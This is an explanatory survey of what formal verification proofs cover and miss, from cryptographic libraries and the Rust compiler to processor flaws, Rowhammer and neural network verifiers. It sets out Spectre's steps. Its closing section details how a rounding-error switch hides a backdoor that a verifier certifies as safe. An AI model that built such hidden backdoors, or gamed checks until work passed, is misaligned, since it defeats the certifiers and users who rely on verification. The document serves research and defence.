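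Another error was in the specification of ML-KEM encryption. ML-KEM converts its data into a form in which multiplication is fast, and has to convert it back before adding anything. The specification left out the second conversion in one place. In both cases the code that people run was correct, and only the mathematical description was wrong.

The last of the three was a false lemma, an intermediate step in a proof. It stated that certain 12-bit numbers, which can be as large as 4,095, all fit in a single bit. The proof checker, F*, would have rejected this, but Cryspen had configured it to accept slow-to-check modules without checking them, and no automated process changed that configuration. Cryspen's documentation listed the module as fully verified.

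The fourth finding was that multiplication in ML-DSA, a digital signature scheme, was specified incorrectly, which undermined the proofs that relied on the specification. Three of the four findings concern the specification, the false lemma concerns a proof that nobody ran, and none was a fault in the compiler or the processor.

Finishing the ML-KEM proofs would almost certainly have exposed the wrong constant in the specification, because correct code does not match an incorrect formula. But Cryspen had told F* to accept, without proof, the step that linked the code to the specification.

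### Cryspen's reply

In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026) took responsibility for the fallback and acknowledged a bug in unverified code around an older verified library, HACL*. Bhargavan wrote that "no bugs have been found in the verified code" so far, and asked readers to report any. In response, Kobeissi's firm published the three ML-KEM findings. It complained that Cryspen had not mentioned the bugs in hpke-rs, had blocked the firm's account, and had closed its proposed fixes and then adopted them days later.

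Bhargavan's statement is correct in a narrow sense, because nobody has shown that libcrux's code is wrong where a proof checker checked it against a correct specification. But it was misleading for users, who relied on documentation that marked some unverified modules as verified. *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, flyingpenguin's commentary on the dispute, puts the share of ML-KEM code with checked proofs at 58.4% and quotes Bhargavan as later telling *The Register* that "we did not do great with these advisories".

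Kobeissi's count deserves some scepticism too. Calling a wrong specification a "vulnerability" is a stretch when the running code was right, and his company, Symbolic Software, sells security reviews. Anyone can check the arithmetic, though, and most of it is sound.

Bhargavan's account of HACL* is perhaps the most useful part of the reply, because it covers nine years of use in products such as Firefox and Linux. HACL* consists of 135,000 lines of generated C and assembly, plus about 1,800 lines of hand-written C that adapt it to each type of computer. The developers found errors in the specifications twice. Users more often found bugs in the hand-written C, usually on machines the developers had not tested. Verdi and Chapar had the same problem earlier, and libcrux had it later with the fallback.

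Kobeissi found the same kinds of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library, but reports that the two projects differed in how well they documented what they had proved and in whether they ran the proofs automatically. *Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026), a follow-up on the tool that Cryspen uses to verify Rust code, describes verification that "covers less than it appears to cover".

### What projects in 2026 say they trust

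Microsoft is moving SymCrypt, the cryptographic library that Windows uses, from C to Rust. In *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026) verified 16,700 lines of SymCrypt's Rust code and new experimental code, using 237,000 lines of Lean. The tool Charon takes an intermediate version of the program from the Rust compiler, and Aeneas translates it into Lean. AI agents write most of the proofs, and Lean's proof kernel checks them, so nobody has to trust the agents.

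The team sets out what readers do have to trust:

- the Rust compiler, Charon and Aeneas
- Lean's proof kernel and two of its faster proof methods, which run compiled code
- hand-written descriptions of the processor's special instructions and of some standard library functions
- the specifications, and the wording of the final theorems
- the programs that call the verified code, which must use it as intended

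The proofs do not cover side channels, so the team looks for leaks of secrets through timing with separate tests on the compiled program.

This list includes most of the places where libcrux failed, and the team has taken precautions at several of them. They copied each standard into Lean almost line by line so that a reviewer can compare the two. Their specifications can also be run, though slowly, and the team tested them on the standards' official examples. This test would have caught both of Cryspen's errors in ML-KEM, because both change the encrypted message. The team also proved facts that a wrong specification would probably violate, such as that decrypting undoes encrypting.

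CopilotVerifier checks the C code generated from NASA's Copilot language, which removes the Copilot-to-C compiler from the trusted base. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* reports that the team found several bugs in that compiler while building the tool, including memory errors and wrong C code. For example, Copilot defines the sign of zero as 0, but the generated C code returned 1. A drone's monitor might have wrongly raised an alarm, or failed to raise one, when a reading was exactly zero.

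Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs are about the compiled code, so, as with the xv6 kernel, nobody has to trust the compiler. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs about 239 small test programs that Google's fuzzing project already used on these libraries. The proofs show that each program exits normally, without a crash or memory error, for any input under 64 megabytes, on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. They do not transfer to the x86 and Arm binaries that most people run. The property is also weak, since an image library that decoded every picture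 as a grey square would satisfy it. The proofs still rule out a large class of attacks, which fuzzing alone could not do.

Now that AI agents write proofs so easily, what those proofs are about has become a more pressing question. In *The proof is in the spec*, a post for a company that sells verification, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that writing the specification and choosing the model are now the bottleneck. Regehr (April 2026) wrote that the core problem of formal verification is working out what somebody has proved and whether it is relevant to what one cares about.

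### Trusting the Rust compiler

Ho and colleagues write that "we trust the Rust toolchain", and they trust it for two jobs. The compiler's type checker rejects programs that could misuse memory, for example by reading data they have already discarded, and the compiler then translates the accepted programs into machine code. Because the type checker has ruled out such mistakes, Aeneas can leave pointers and memory out of the Lean version, which makes the proofs far easier.

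In *Rust's Type Checker Implementation Is Unsound*, Sim, Ryu and Hong (2026) studied 30 reports, filed between January 2022 and September 2025, of the type checker accepting programs it should have rejected. They chose most of these from 969 reports about Rust's types. Some of the faults allowed memory errors, while others had milder effects, such as confusing behaviour. Most had existed since the affected feature was introduced and took a long time to find.

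If a verified program contained one of these mistakes, its Lean version could be free of memory problems while the real program had them. The proof about the Lean version would be correct but useless as evidence about the real program.

This is unlikely in SymCrypt, because the faults that lead to memory errors typically need unusual combinations of Rust's more advanced features, while cryptographic code mostly does arithmetic on fixed-size arrays. Aeneas also rejects several of the riskier features. An honest programmer is very unlikely to trigger one of the 30 faults without noticing. The risk would be greater with a programmer who tried to trigger one, or with an automated system that tries thousands of variations until something passes the checks.

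The study also weakens the argument that heavy use makes a compiler trustworthy. Rust has many users, yet most of these faults persisted through successive versions. Sim and colleagues point out that existing tools for testing the Rust compiler had found crashes but no faults of this kind, because a tool can detect that the compiler wrongly accepted a program only if it has the correct answer to compare against.

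### What a search can miss

Testers have good reason to look where they expect to find faults. Of the 2⁶⁴ sizes a program could pass to Lean's runtime, only 24 make the addition wrap around, so someone choosing sizes at random would almost certainly never hit one. The agent found the overflow by trying the largest possible number, an obvious test because programmers have so often forgotten to handle it.

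The 105 million runs call for similar caution. If they had been independent random trials, a standard rule of thumb would put the chance of a memory error at no more than about 3 in 105 million per run, or 1 in 35 million. That bound would apply only to inputs like those the fuzzers generated, and attackers can choose different ones.

The counts do not measure how common faults are in each layer, because they also depend on where researchers looked. Kobeissi compared specifications with published standards and found errors in specifications. Fonseca and colleagues concentrated on source code and specifications, so they may have missed bugs elsewhere. A layer with no known bugs may be sound, or nobody may have searched it.

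None of these searches was designed to find faults in processors. Csmith's large comparison of GCC and LLVM versions ran every program on machines with the same model of Intel chip. If that chip had added two numbers wrongly, the compiled programs would probably all have given the same wrong answer, and the comparison would have missed the fault.

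## Processors beneath verified code since 2018

Software relies on a processor to follow its instruction set architecture (ISA), such as x86, Arm or RISC-V. The ISA is the published description of what each instruction does to memory and to the registers, which hold the values the processor is working on. The proofs about the seL4 and xv6 binaries use mathematical models of an ISA, so their guarantees hold only on a chip that behaves like the model.

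An ISA does not specify how long an instruction takes, so chip designers may use any shortcut that gives the same results as running the instructions one at a time. Until 2018, engineers generally assumed that such shortcuts were harmless.

### Guessing past a bounds check

One of these shortcuts is speculative execution. Fetching a value from main memory can take several hundred clock cycles. If the program's next step depends on that value, the processor guesses which path the program will take, based on what happened before. It saves a copy of its registers and continues along that path. If the guess is wrong, it restores the registers and takes the other path.

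In January 2018, Kocher, Genkin and colleagues (2018), in *Spectre Attacks*, showed that a discarded guess can reveal secrets. Their main example is equivalent to these two lines of C:

```
if (x < size)
    y = table[list[x] * 256];
```

The list has `size` entries, and `x` comes from someone the program does not trust. The first line is a bounds check, which should stop anyone from reading beyond the end of the list. The attack gets around it in five steps:

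1. The attacker runs the code several times with valid values of `x`, so the processor's record of past outcomes favours "the check succeeds".
2. The attacker supplies an `x` far too large, chosen so that `list[x]` would fall on a secret byte elsewhere in memory. Suppose the byte is 83. The value of `size` is not in the cache, so the processor has to wait for it to arrive from main memory.
3. While it waits, the processor guesses that the check will succeed. It reads 83, multiplies it by 256 and fetches entry 21,248 of the table, which puts a copy of that entry in the cache.
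4. The value of `size` arrives, and the processor discards its work and restores the registers. `y` never changes.
5. The attacker times a read from each of the 256 places in the table that step 3 could have fetched. One read is fast because its entry is already in the cache. It is entry 21,248, and 21,248 / 256 = 83.

The code multiplies by 256 because the cache copies memory in blocks, typically of 64 or 128 bytes. Without the multiplication, neighbouring values would share a block and the attacker could not tell them apart.

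Kocher and colleagues' test program read about 10 kilobytes a second on a laptop with an Intel processor. A JavaScript version, which a web page could contain, read the private memory of the browser process running it. The attack worked on chips from Intel and AMD and on Arm-based phone chips from Samsung and Qualcomm. In a second form of the attack, the processor guesses the wrong destination for a jump, and the victim program briefly runs instructions from another part of its own code.

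Software makers added defences, but Retbleed, an attack published in 2022, got around one of the main ones. Its discoverers measured slowdowns under Linux of up to 14% on affected AMD chips and 39% on Intel chips with the new fixes applied.

### Why the proof stays true

A specification for the two lines of C would require that `y` take the value from the table if `x` is smaller than `size`, and keep its old value otherwise. The code meets this specification for every `x`, including the attacker's. Running the code twice with the same oversized `x` but different secrets shows what the proof misses.

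| After the code has run | Secret byte is 83 | Secret byte is 84 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of `y` | unchanged | unchanged |
| Registers and main memory | as specified | as specified |
| Table entry in the cache | 21,248 | 21,504 |

A proof of correctness covers the first two rows, because the ISA describes only registers and memory. A proof about the compiled binary covers no more, because its model of the processor has no cache or clock.

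seL4's confidentiality proof also compares two runs that differ only in a secret, and it shows that a program without access to the secret can observe no difference between them. But the proof's hardware model leaves out timing, and Spectre made that known gap much easier to exploit, because the victim's code does not have to contain a mistake.

### Time protection for seL4

Operating systems already provide memory protection, which stops one program from reading another's memory. In *Time Protection* (2018), Ge, Chothia and colleagues proposed an equivalent for timing and built it into an experimental version of seL4. They grouped programs into security domains and tried to remove every piece of hardware state through which one domain could affect another's speed.

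State inside a processor core, such as its smallest caches and its record of past branches, has to be reset whenever the core switches domains. The larger caches are too slow to empty each time, so the operating system divides them by a technique called page colouring. A page is the unit in which the operating system hands out memory, usually 4 KiB, and its address limits where in a large cache its contents can go. Pages that compete for the same part of the cache have the same "colour". The number of colours is

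cache size / (number of ways × page size),

where the number of ways is how many blocks can share one position in the cache. The Arm board in the tests had a 1 MiB cache with 16 ways, which gives 1 MiB / (16 × 4 KiB) = 16 colours. If two domains never receive pages of the same colour, neither can push the other's data out of that cache.

Programs can leak information through a shared kernel. In one experiment, a program signalled to another by making different system calls, because each call left the kernel's code and data in different parts of the cache. The receiver learned 0.79 bits every two milliseconds, or about 395 bits a second. When Ge and colleagues gave each domain its own copy of the kernel, the leak fell to 0.0006 bits per attempt.

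Even emptying a cache can reveal information, because it takes longer when there is more changed data to write back to memory. The kernel therefore waits until a fixed time has passed before running the next domain. It also blocks interrupts that belong to other domains.

The table gives some of the leaks between programs taking turns on one core, in thousandths of a bit per attempt.

| Cache | No protection | Emptying all caches | Time protection |
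|---|---|---|---|
| x86, smallest data cache | 4,000 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| x86, second-level cache | 2,700 | 2.3 | 50.5 |
| Arm, smallest data cache | 2,000 | 1 | 30.2 |
| Arm, second-level cache | 1,900 | 21 | 1.4 |

Random noise can produce a small reading even when a channel is closed, so the team calculated the largest reading that noise alone could produce. The 30.2 on Arm was below that limit, which was 39.7, so there was no evidence of a leak. On x86 the limit was only 3.7, so the reading of 50.5 showed a real leak. Ge and colleagues attributed it to the prefetcher, which loads data before a program asks for it. With the prefetcher switched off, the reading fell to 6.4, still a little above that test's limit of 4.1.

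With the protection, switching domains on x86 took 30 microseconds, compared with 271 for emptying every cache, and most benchmark programs slowed down by less than 2%. But it could not reset some processor state, because x86 gave the operating system no way to do so. Other researchers later added an instruction called `fence.t` to an open-source RISC-V core. The instruction resets all such state and then waits for a set time, and adding it took 0.4% more silicon.

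### Trying to prove it

Heiser and Klein (2019), in *Can We Prove Time Protection?*, expected that a proof would be possible on suitable hardware. The proof would not need to reason about time. If the hardware state is completely divided between domains, one domain can affect another's speed only by touching the other's share, which a proof about memory can describe.

In *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023), Buckley, Sison and colleagues attempted that proof and found it much harder than it sounds. One obstacle is that proving code correct does not guarantee secrecy. For example, if the specification of a random number generator says only that it returns a whole number, code that returns a secret number satisfies it.

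seL4's existing proofs avoid the problem with a specification that leaves open nothing a program can observe. That is impossible for caches, because chip makers deliberately leave the details unspecified and change them from one model to the next.

Buckley and colleagues therefore record a set of "touched addresses" instead of trying to predict the exact sequence of memory accesses. The set contains every location the kernel *might* use while it runs on behalf of a domain. The proof still holds if the set includes many locations the kernel never uses, as long as the whole set lies within that domain's share.

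They proved that any system that tracks touched addresses in this way has time protection if its hardware meets a stated list of requirements. They had not yet connected this theorem to seL4. The kernel changes had broken parts of seL4's million-line proof, and the repairs were unfinished. The work also covered only a single core and domains that never communicate with each other, which excludes most useful systems.

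### Contracts for what a chip may leak

Cryptographers usually rely instead on the program's author to keep secrets away from anything that affects timing. The author needs to know what affects it, and a *leakage contract* adds that information to the ISA. Under the most common contract, called constant-time, a processor's timing may depend only on which way each branch goes, which memory addresses the program uses, and the inputs to instructions whose duration varies.

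The division of labour works only if the chip satisfies the contract. Lau, Erbsen and Chlipala (2026) note in *Granite* that the verified library HACL* assumes multiplication always takes the same time, but on some Arm and older x86 chips it does not.

To state the contract precisely, let *P* be the public information, including the program, and let *s* be the secrets. Let *L*(*P*, *s*) be the list of permitted leaks when the program runs exactly as the ISA describes. Let *T*(*P*, *s*) be what an observer sees, clock cycle by clock cycle, when the real design runs it. The processor honours the contract if, for every *P*,

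whenever *L*(*P*, *s*₁) = *L*(*P*, *s*₂) for all secrets *s*₁ and *s*₂, then *T*(*P*, *s*₁) = *T*(*P*, *s*₂) for all *s*₁ and *s*₂.

In the Spectre example, the contract permits the chip to leak only that the bounds check failed, which is the same whether the secret is 83 or 84. But the timings an attacker measures differ between the two values, so the chip breaks the contract, and the secret leaks even if the programmer followed every rule.

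### Proofs that reach the processor's design

Chip designers describe processors in hardware description languages such as Verilog, and tools turn the text into circuits. A proof can therefore cover a processor's design much as it covers a program.

Two projects connected proofs about software to proofs about the processor running it. *Verified Compilation on a Verified Processor* (2019) joined the verified compiler for CakeML, a functional programming language, to a small purpose-built processor called Silver. *Integration Verification across Software and Hardware for a Simple Embedded System*, by Erbsen and colleagues (2021), covered a device that switches a light on and off in response to network packets, from its program down to its RISC-V processor. Both systems are tiny compared with a phone or a server, and neither proof dealt with timing leaks.

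Granite deals with correctness and timing together. Its main example is a RISC-V core with a four-stage pipeline, so up to four instructions can be in progress at once. The core predicts branches and handles interrupts. The proof is in Rocq, the proof assistant formerly called Coq.

The proof compares the real core with a *shadow core*, an imaginary copy that never receives a secret. The shadow core's data memory starts filled with dummy values such as zeros. When the real core uses secret data to decide a branch or compute a memory address, the shadow core gets only the branch outcome or the address, because the contract permits those to leak.

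The core's multiplier finishes early if either input is zero, so the contract lists whether an input was zero as leaked information. The shadow core then multiplies zeros if an input was zero and nonzero dummy numbers otherwise.

Lau and colleagues proved that the real core and the shadow core always take the same number of cycles. The shadow core's timing can depend only on public information and permitted leaks, so the same is true of the real core's timing.

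The proof also exposed a mistake in the constant-time contract. On an interrupt, the processor jumps to an address held in a special register, so a program that writes a secret to that register affects which instructions run next. The contract had omitted these writes, as had an earlier project that verified constant-time programs for RISC-V. Lau and colleagues could not complete the proof until they added these writes to the contract.

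They then compiled an ordinary C implementation of the cipher Salsa20 with a standard toolchain. A small verified analysis program marked each value in the binary as public or secret and accepted the binary in under a second. Together, the two proofs show that this binary leaks no secret data through timing when it runs on this core. As with the xv6 kernel, this result doesn't require trusting the compiler, and here it doesn't require trusting the contract either.

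### What remains under Granite

The paper's list of the trusted base contains these items:

- the contract, about 700 lines, which drops out when a proof about a particular program joins the two ends
- a definition of what an attacker can observe
- a model of memory and a model of the outside world
- Rocq's proof kernel
- about 200 lines of code that print the verified design as SystemVerilog, a newer form of Verilog

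Granite's model of memory matters most for anyone worried about Spectre. It assumes that response times may depend on the addresses a program uses but not on the data stored there. Real caches have to satisfy this assumption, and Granite does not verify any caches.

The core also avoids speculative execution, the hardest part of the problem. It guesses which instructions to *fetch*, but executes each one only after all earlier ones have finished, so a guess never causes it to read a secret. By contrast, the Intel laptop in Kocher and colleagues' tests could run 188 simple instructions between the bounds check and the illegal read. Several researchers have designed defences for processors that run this far ahead, but according to Lau and colleagues nobody has verified one in a processor's actual design.

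The proof has other limits. The core runs a selection of RISC-V instructions on a single hardware thread, and programs cannot modify their own code. The proof does not cover power consumption or physical access to the chip.

The list also stops at the printed Verilog. Lau and colleagues confirmed that open-source tools could turn it into a configuration for an FPGA, a ready-made chip that users can configure to act as a chosen circuit, but they had not yet built it into a complete system and tested it. The tools that lay out the circuit are unverified, much as gcc was for seL4, and an FPGA is itself a manufactured chip. A proof about Verilog also cannot show that a factory made a purpose-built chip as the Verilog describes.

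### An instruction that ignores memory protection

Spectre leaks data that a program should not see, but design errors in some chips also let a program change such data. *GhostWrite vulnerability breaks integrity of T-Head RISC-V CPU* (Michely, 2024) describes a flaw in the XuanTie C910, a RISC-V processor from Alibaba's subsidiary T-Head. The flaw lets any program running on the processor read and write physical memory directly, bypassing the address translation that keeps programs apart. It also gives programs access to devices such as disks and network cards.

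Any program running on the C910 could overwrite even a verified kernel, although the kernel's proof would still hold for the RISC-V model.

Fabian Thomas and Michael Schwarz, of the CISPA research centre in Germany, found the flaw with the method Csmith uses on compilers. They ran the same instructions on all five consumer-grade RISC-V processors then available and investigated every difference in the results. The comparison also revealed flaws in two other T-Head chips that let an ordinary program halt the processor.

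The comparison works well for RISC-V because several companies design chips for it independently. It cannot find a fault that all five share. It is also less useful for instructions that one company has added for itself. RISC-V allows such additions and has no central register of them, so the same code can mean different things on different chips.

T-Head learned of the flaws in February 2024, but no update had fixed any of them when the researchers published them that August. The only way to block GhostWrite was to switch off the chip's vector extension, the instructions that process many numbers at once, which also disabled some of the chip's core functions. The cloud provider Scaleway had just started renting out machines with this processor.

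### AMD's microcode and a published key

Manufacturers can repair some design errors after selling a chip by updating its microcode, which implements many of its instructions. Thompson expected a backdoor to be hardest to detect in microcode. As late as 2017, Koppe, Kollenda and colleagues noted in *Reverse Engineering x86 Processor Microcode* that very little was known about how it worked inside, because manufacturers keep both the microcode and the update mechanism secret.

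A processor should accept updates only from its manufacturer. AMD signs each update, and the processor checks the signature before installing it. To keep this check small, the processor uses short fingerprints of AMD's public key and of the update. The check is secure only if nobody can produce a second key or update with the same fingerprint.

AMD computed these fingerprints with CMAC, which is meant for a different job, letting two parties who share a secret key detect changes to their messages. Anyone who has the key can construct a different message with the same result. Every processor needs the key to do the check, so extracting it from a single chip would be enough to forge a match.

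Researchers at Google recognised the key. In an account quoted in a March 2025 post to the oss-security mailing list, they said it was the example key printed in a US government standard, and that AMD had reused it from the first generation of Zen processors to at least the fourth. They used it to make their own updates and their own signing keys, which the processors accepted as AMD's.

A proof that AMD's code computed CMAC correctly would have found nothing wrong, because the mistake was in choosing CMAC.

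INCIBE's *CVE-2024-36347* (2025) rates the flaw as medium because an attacker must already be an administrator of the machine. That rating is sensible for a personal computer, where an administrator can already do nearly anything. It is much less reassuring for confidential computing, where a cloud customer relies on the processor to protect data from the company that owns and administers the machine. Every proof about a binary depends on instructions doing what the ISA specifies, but INCIBE lists a loss of "integrity of x86 instruction execution" among the possible consequences, which means that they might no longer do so.

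Unlike the backdoor that Thompson had in mind, a forged update disappears when the machine loses power. An attacker therefore has to load it again each time, and defenders can look for whatever loads it.

Google reported the flaw to AMD in September 2024, and the two companies published it in February 2025. AMD replaced CMAC with a secure function, but the repair must be in place before the processor accepts its first update, so it comes with the firmware that starts the computer. Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) lists server processors from Zen 1 to Zen 5 as affected. It warns that machines without the new firmware cannot use AMD's newer microcode because they do not recognise the new signatures. These machines must stay on a version from October 2025, so owners who never update the firmware will also miss later repairs.

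### Chips that compute wrongly without reporting it

Even a perfectly designed processor can leave the factory with a defect or develop one with age. A defective chip that crashes gets replaced, but large companies have found that some give wrong answers to a few particular calculations and otherwise run normally. Engineers call this silent data corruption.

*Cores that don't count* (2021), by Hochschild and colleagues at Google, reported a few faulty cores in every several thousand machines. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021), by Dixit and colleagues at Meta, reported that tests on hundreds of thousands of machines had found hundreds of faulty processors. Both reports suggest a rate of roughly one machine in a thousand. On one of Meta's cores, the whole-number part of 1.1⁵³ came out as 0 instead of 156. A program that used this calculation to work out a file's size treated the file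 as empty and left it out.

One of Google's processor cores encrypted data incorrectly, but its decryption errors exactly cancelled the encryption errors. A test that encrypted and decrypted a message on that core would pass, and the data was unreadable only when decrypted on another machine. The SymCrypt team's proof that decrypting undoes encrypting does not rule out this failure, because it assumes that the core does arithmetic correctly.

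For one laptop, a chance of one in a thousand is small. For a job that needs 2,000 machines at once, the chance that at least one of them is faulty would be

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86%,

if the machines are independent and nobody has tested them beforehand. Training a large AI model is a job of this kind. Google's report on its Gemini models in 2023 expected silent corruption to affect training every week or two. Meta's report on Llama 3, from 2024, counted 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training on about 16,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation. Six were due to silent corruption, which is one every nine days.

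Those six are only the ones somebody noticed, so the real number could be higher. Google's engineers looked for wrong results by repeating a computation and comparing the answers. This works only if the computation is exactly repeatable, as a build must be before anyone can check it by rebuilding.

### Bit flips in a GPU's memory

Attackers can also cause memory errors deliberately. Main memory stores each bit as a tiny electrical charge, in long rows of cells. Reading one row repeatedly makes the charge in neighbouring rows leak, and if enough leaks before the memory's next routine refresh, a bit changes. In this attack, called Rowhammer, the program only reads memory that it is allowed to read.

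Granite models memory as a map from addresses to bytes, in which a byte changes only when something writes to it. The seL4 Foundation says its proofs' predictions no longer apply if a cosmic ray changes memory. Attackers can deliberately cause the same effect with Rowhammer.

Newer memory has tended to be more vulnerable. In laboratory tests, it took about 139,000 reads of a row to change a bit in DDR3, an older type of computer memory, and 4,800 in LPDDR4, a type used in phones. Manufacturers added a defence that refreshes the neighbours of heavily used rows early, but researchers have repeatedly found patterns of reads that get past it.

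*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) demonstrated the first Rowhammer attack on a separate graphics card, an NVIDIA A6000 with 48 gigabytes of memory. The attack produced eight bit flips, with at least one in each of the four memory banks tested. The card has between 192 and 384 banks, so the tests covered only 1 to 2% of them.

One flip was enough to ruin an AI model. The weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, were stored in a 16-bit format with one bit for the sign, five for the exponent *e* and ten for the fraction *f*. A weight's size is

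2^(*e* − 15) × (1 + *f*/1024).

The first bit of the exponent is worth 16. In nearly all weights smaller than 2 it is 0, and if it becomes 1, the weight grows by a factor of 2¹⁶ = 65,536. A weight of 0.125 becomes 8,192, which makes every calculation that uses it badly wrong. Lin and colleagues tried this on five image-recognition models, whose accuracy fell by between 56% and 80%.

The attack works only if the attacker can run programs on the same GPU as the victim, as can happen when cloud customers take turns on one card, and can get an important weight stored where a bit can flip. Lin and colleagues also assumed that the card's error correction was off. Error correction slows the card somewhat and uses some of its memory, and cloud companies let customers disable it.

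Later attacks need less from the victim. *GPUBreach* (2026) describes bit flips in the GPU's page tables, which determine what memory each program may use. The flips gave an ordinary program access to all of the GPU's memory. The researchers could then steal data and alter code unnoticed, and they went on to take control of the host computer.

They did so even with the protection that restricts which parts of the computer's memory a device can reach. Drivers in the operating system kernel rely on what the GPU sends back, and the paper calls for re-evaluating that trust. For a system with a verified kernel, this is an example of what the seL4 Foundation warns about with devices, and a proof about a GPU driver could not assume that the GPU works correctly.

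Error correction remains a sensible defence against Rowhammer. It usually repairs a single wrong bit in a group and detects two, so scattered flips do little harm. But *GPUThor* (September 2026) extends Rowhammer to GPUs with error correction switched on.

Checking a model's file against a published fingerprint does not detect the flip, because it happens in the GPU's memory after the file has loaded. Detecting it would require checking the weights again while the model is running, with code that either runs on the same GPU or first copies the weights out of it.

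## Neural network verifiers and the software that runs models, since 2020

A fingerprint check shows that a file of weights is the right one, but the model's behavior also depends on the arithmetic that combines the weights with an input and on the software that schedules it. Researchers have written proofs about neural networks since the 2010s, but most assume exact arithmetic, which computers do not use to run networks.

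### What a neural network verifier proves

A neural network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the result on, usually after replacing a negative result with zero. In an image classifier, the last layer gives every possible label a score, and the classifier picks the label with the highest score.

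Tiny changes to an image, too small for a person to see, can make a classifier choose a different label. A neural network verifier tries to prove that this cannot happen near a given image. If *N*(*x*) is the list of scores for image *x*, the verifier has to show that

for every image *x*′ within distance *ε* of *x*, the top label in *N*(*x*′) is the top label in *N*(*x*).

If pixels run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the distance is the largest change to any one pixel, and *ε* is 0.1, the property means that changing every pixel by up to 0.1 cannot change the label. The property doesn't require the label to be correct, so a network that labels every image "cat" satisfies it.

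Complete verifiers settle the question either way, given enough time. MIPVerify, for example, turns the network into a large set of equations and inequalities and gives them to a commercial solver. Incomplete verifiers are faster but sometimes cannot decide. Some calculate a Lipschitz constant *L*, which limits how quickly the top label's lead can shrink as the image changes. A label with a lead of *m* is safe whenever *m* > *L* × *ε*. With a lead of 2, an *L* of 5 and an *ε* of 0.3, the lead can shrink by at most 1.5, so the label cannot change.

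### Why the order of addition matters

Computers store most of a network's numbers in floating-point formats, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. The 32-bit format has 24 significant bits, and the numbers it can hold around 100 million are 8 apart. Adding 1 to 100,000,000 therefore gives 100,000,000 again, so

(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0, but (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1.

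A neuron may add up thousands of products, and the software uses the order that runs fastest on the chip. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a program that added the same eight numbers, whose exact sum is zero, in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different results.

Rounding can also break properties that hold in exact arithmetic. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) gives the example of SoftSign, a function that some networks apply to each neuron's result. Mathematically, its value never falls as the input rises, but in 32-bit arithmetic it sometimes does.

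These errors are usually tiny and change a label only when two scores are almost equal. But a verifier's guarantee covers every image within the distance, including those with such close scores.

### Images that a verifier wrongly certified

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, looked for such images on purpose. They trained one small classifier on handwritten digits (a dataset called MNIST) and another on small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). For each of 32 images from each dataset, they worked in three steps:

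1. They dimmed the image until MIPVerify only just certified it. Dimming it by another ten-millionth would have made MIPVerify refuse.
2. They used MIPVerify to find the image within the allowed distance that came closest to changing the label.
3. They nudged small patches of that image at random, by at most 0.0000002 per pixel, and kept each nudge that brought the wrong label closer.

They ran the third step against five routines that PyTorch, a widely used neural network framework, could use for the layers that slide a small grid of weights across the image. The table shows the number of images, out of 32, for which they found a mislabelled image that MIPVerify had ruled out.

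| Routine | Digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Processor, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| Processor, default | 3 | 12 |
| GPU, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| GPU, NVIDIA's implicit matrix method | 3 | 6 |
| GPU, Winograd method | 7 | 25 |

They succeeded in 82 of 320 cases, 32 of them with the Winograd method, which is faster but produces more rounding error. All five routines are mathematically equivalent but round differently, so a certificate that holds for one may be false for another.

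The dimmed images were at the edge of what MIPVerify would accept, where few ordinary photographs would fall. CROWN, an incomplete verifier, certified 29 of the 32 original digits. It certified none of the dimmed ones, because its rough estimates left a margin that happened to be larger than the rounding errors.

That margin did not protect CROWN against someone who could design the network. Jia and Rinard built a network with a neuron that CROWN proved would never switch on, then found inputs that switched it on in all five routines. To save time, CROWN had merged several layers into one. This is harmless in exact arithmetic, but the merged layer rounds differently from the real network.

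Jia and Rinard argue that verifying a distance of 0.1 and promising only 0.09999 does not reliably protect against rounding errors, because an attacker can design a network that magnifies them by any amount. They prefer networks whose weights and intermediate results are all multiples of fixed steps. If the exact answer must be a whole number and the error is always below one half, rounding to the nearest whole number removes the error.

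### A switch made from a rounding error

In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) used rounding to hide a backdoor in a network. They had in mind a future in which an authority must certify networks before use, and a dishonest developer submits one with a backdoor.

Their design centres on a neuron that calculates *ω* − *ω* + 1, where *ω* is a huge number such as 10¹⁷. Their network used the 64-bit format, which has 53 significant bits, so adding 1 to 10¹⁷ leaves it unchanged. The developer's software added the 1 last and got 1. The solver inside MIPVerify combined the terms in a different order, which its makers keep secret, and got 0. The neuron therefore worked as a switch that was on when the network ran and off in the verifier's calculation.

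Zombori and colleagues tried 8,500 combinations of settings with each of three solvers, and MIPVerify gave the wrong answer every time. They then added the switch to a digit classifier that other researchers had trained to resist small changes to its input. If the top left pixel, which is always black in MNIST, was brighter than 0.05, the altered network shifted its answer by one, so that a 3 became a 4.

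For the network with a backdoor, MIPVerify reported that an attacker could cause an error on 4.38% of the test images, the same figure as for the network without one. The true figure was 100%, because an attacker could trigger the backdoor by slightly brightening one pixel, well within the allowed distance of 0.1.

A weight of 10¹⁷ would make any reviewer suspicious, but the developer can spread it over many layers, since fifty weights of about 2.2 multiply to roughly the same number. Zombori and colleagues tested this with 20 and 50 layers, and MIPVerify was still wrong nearly every time.

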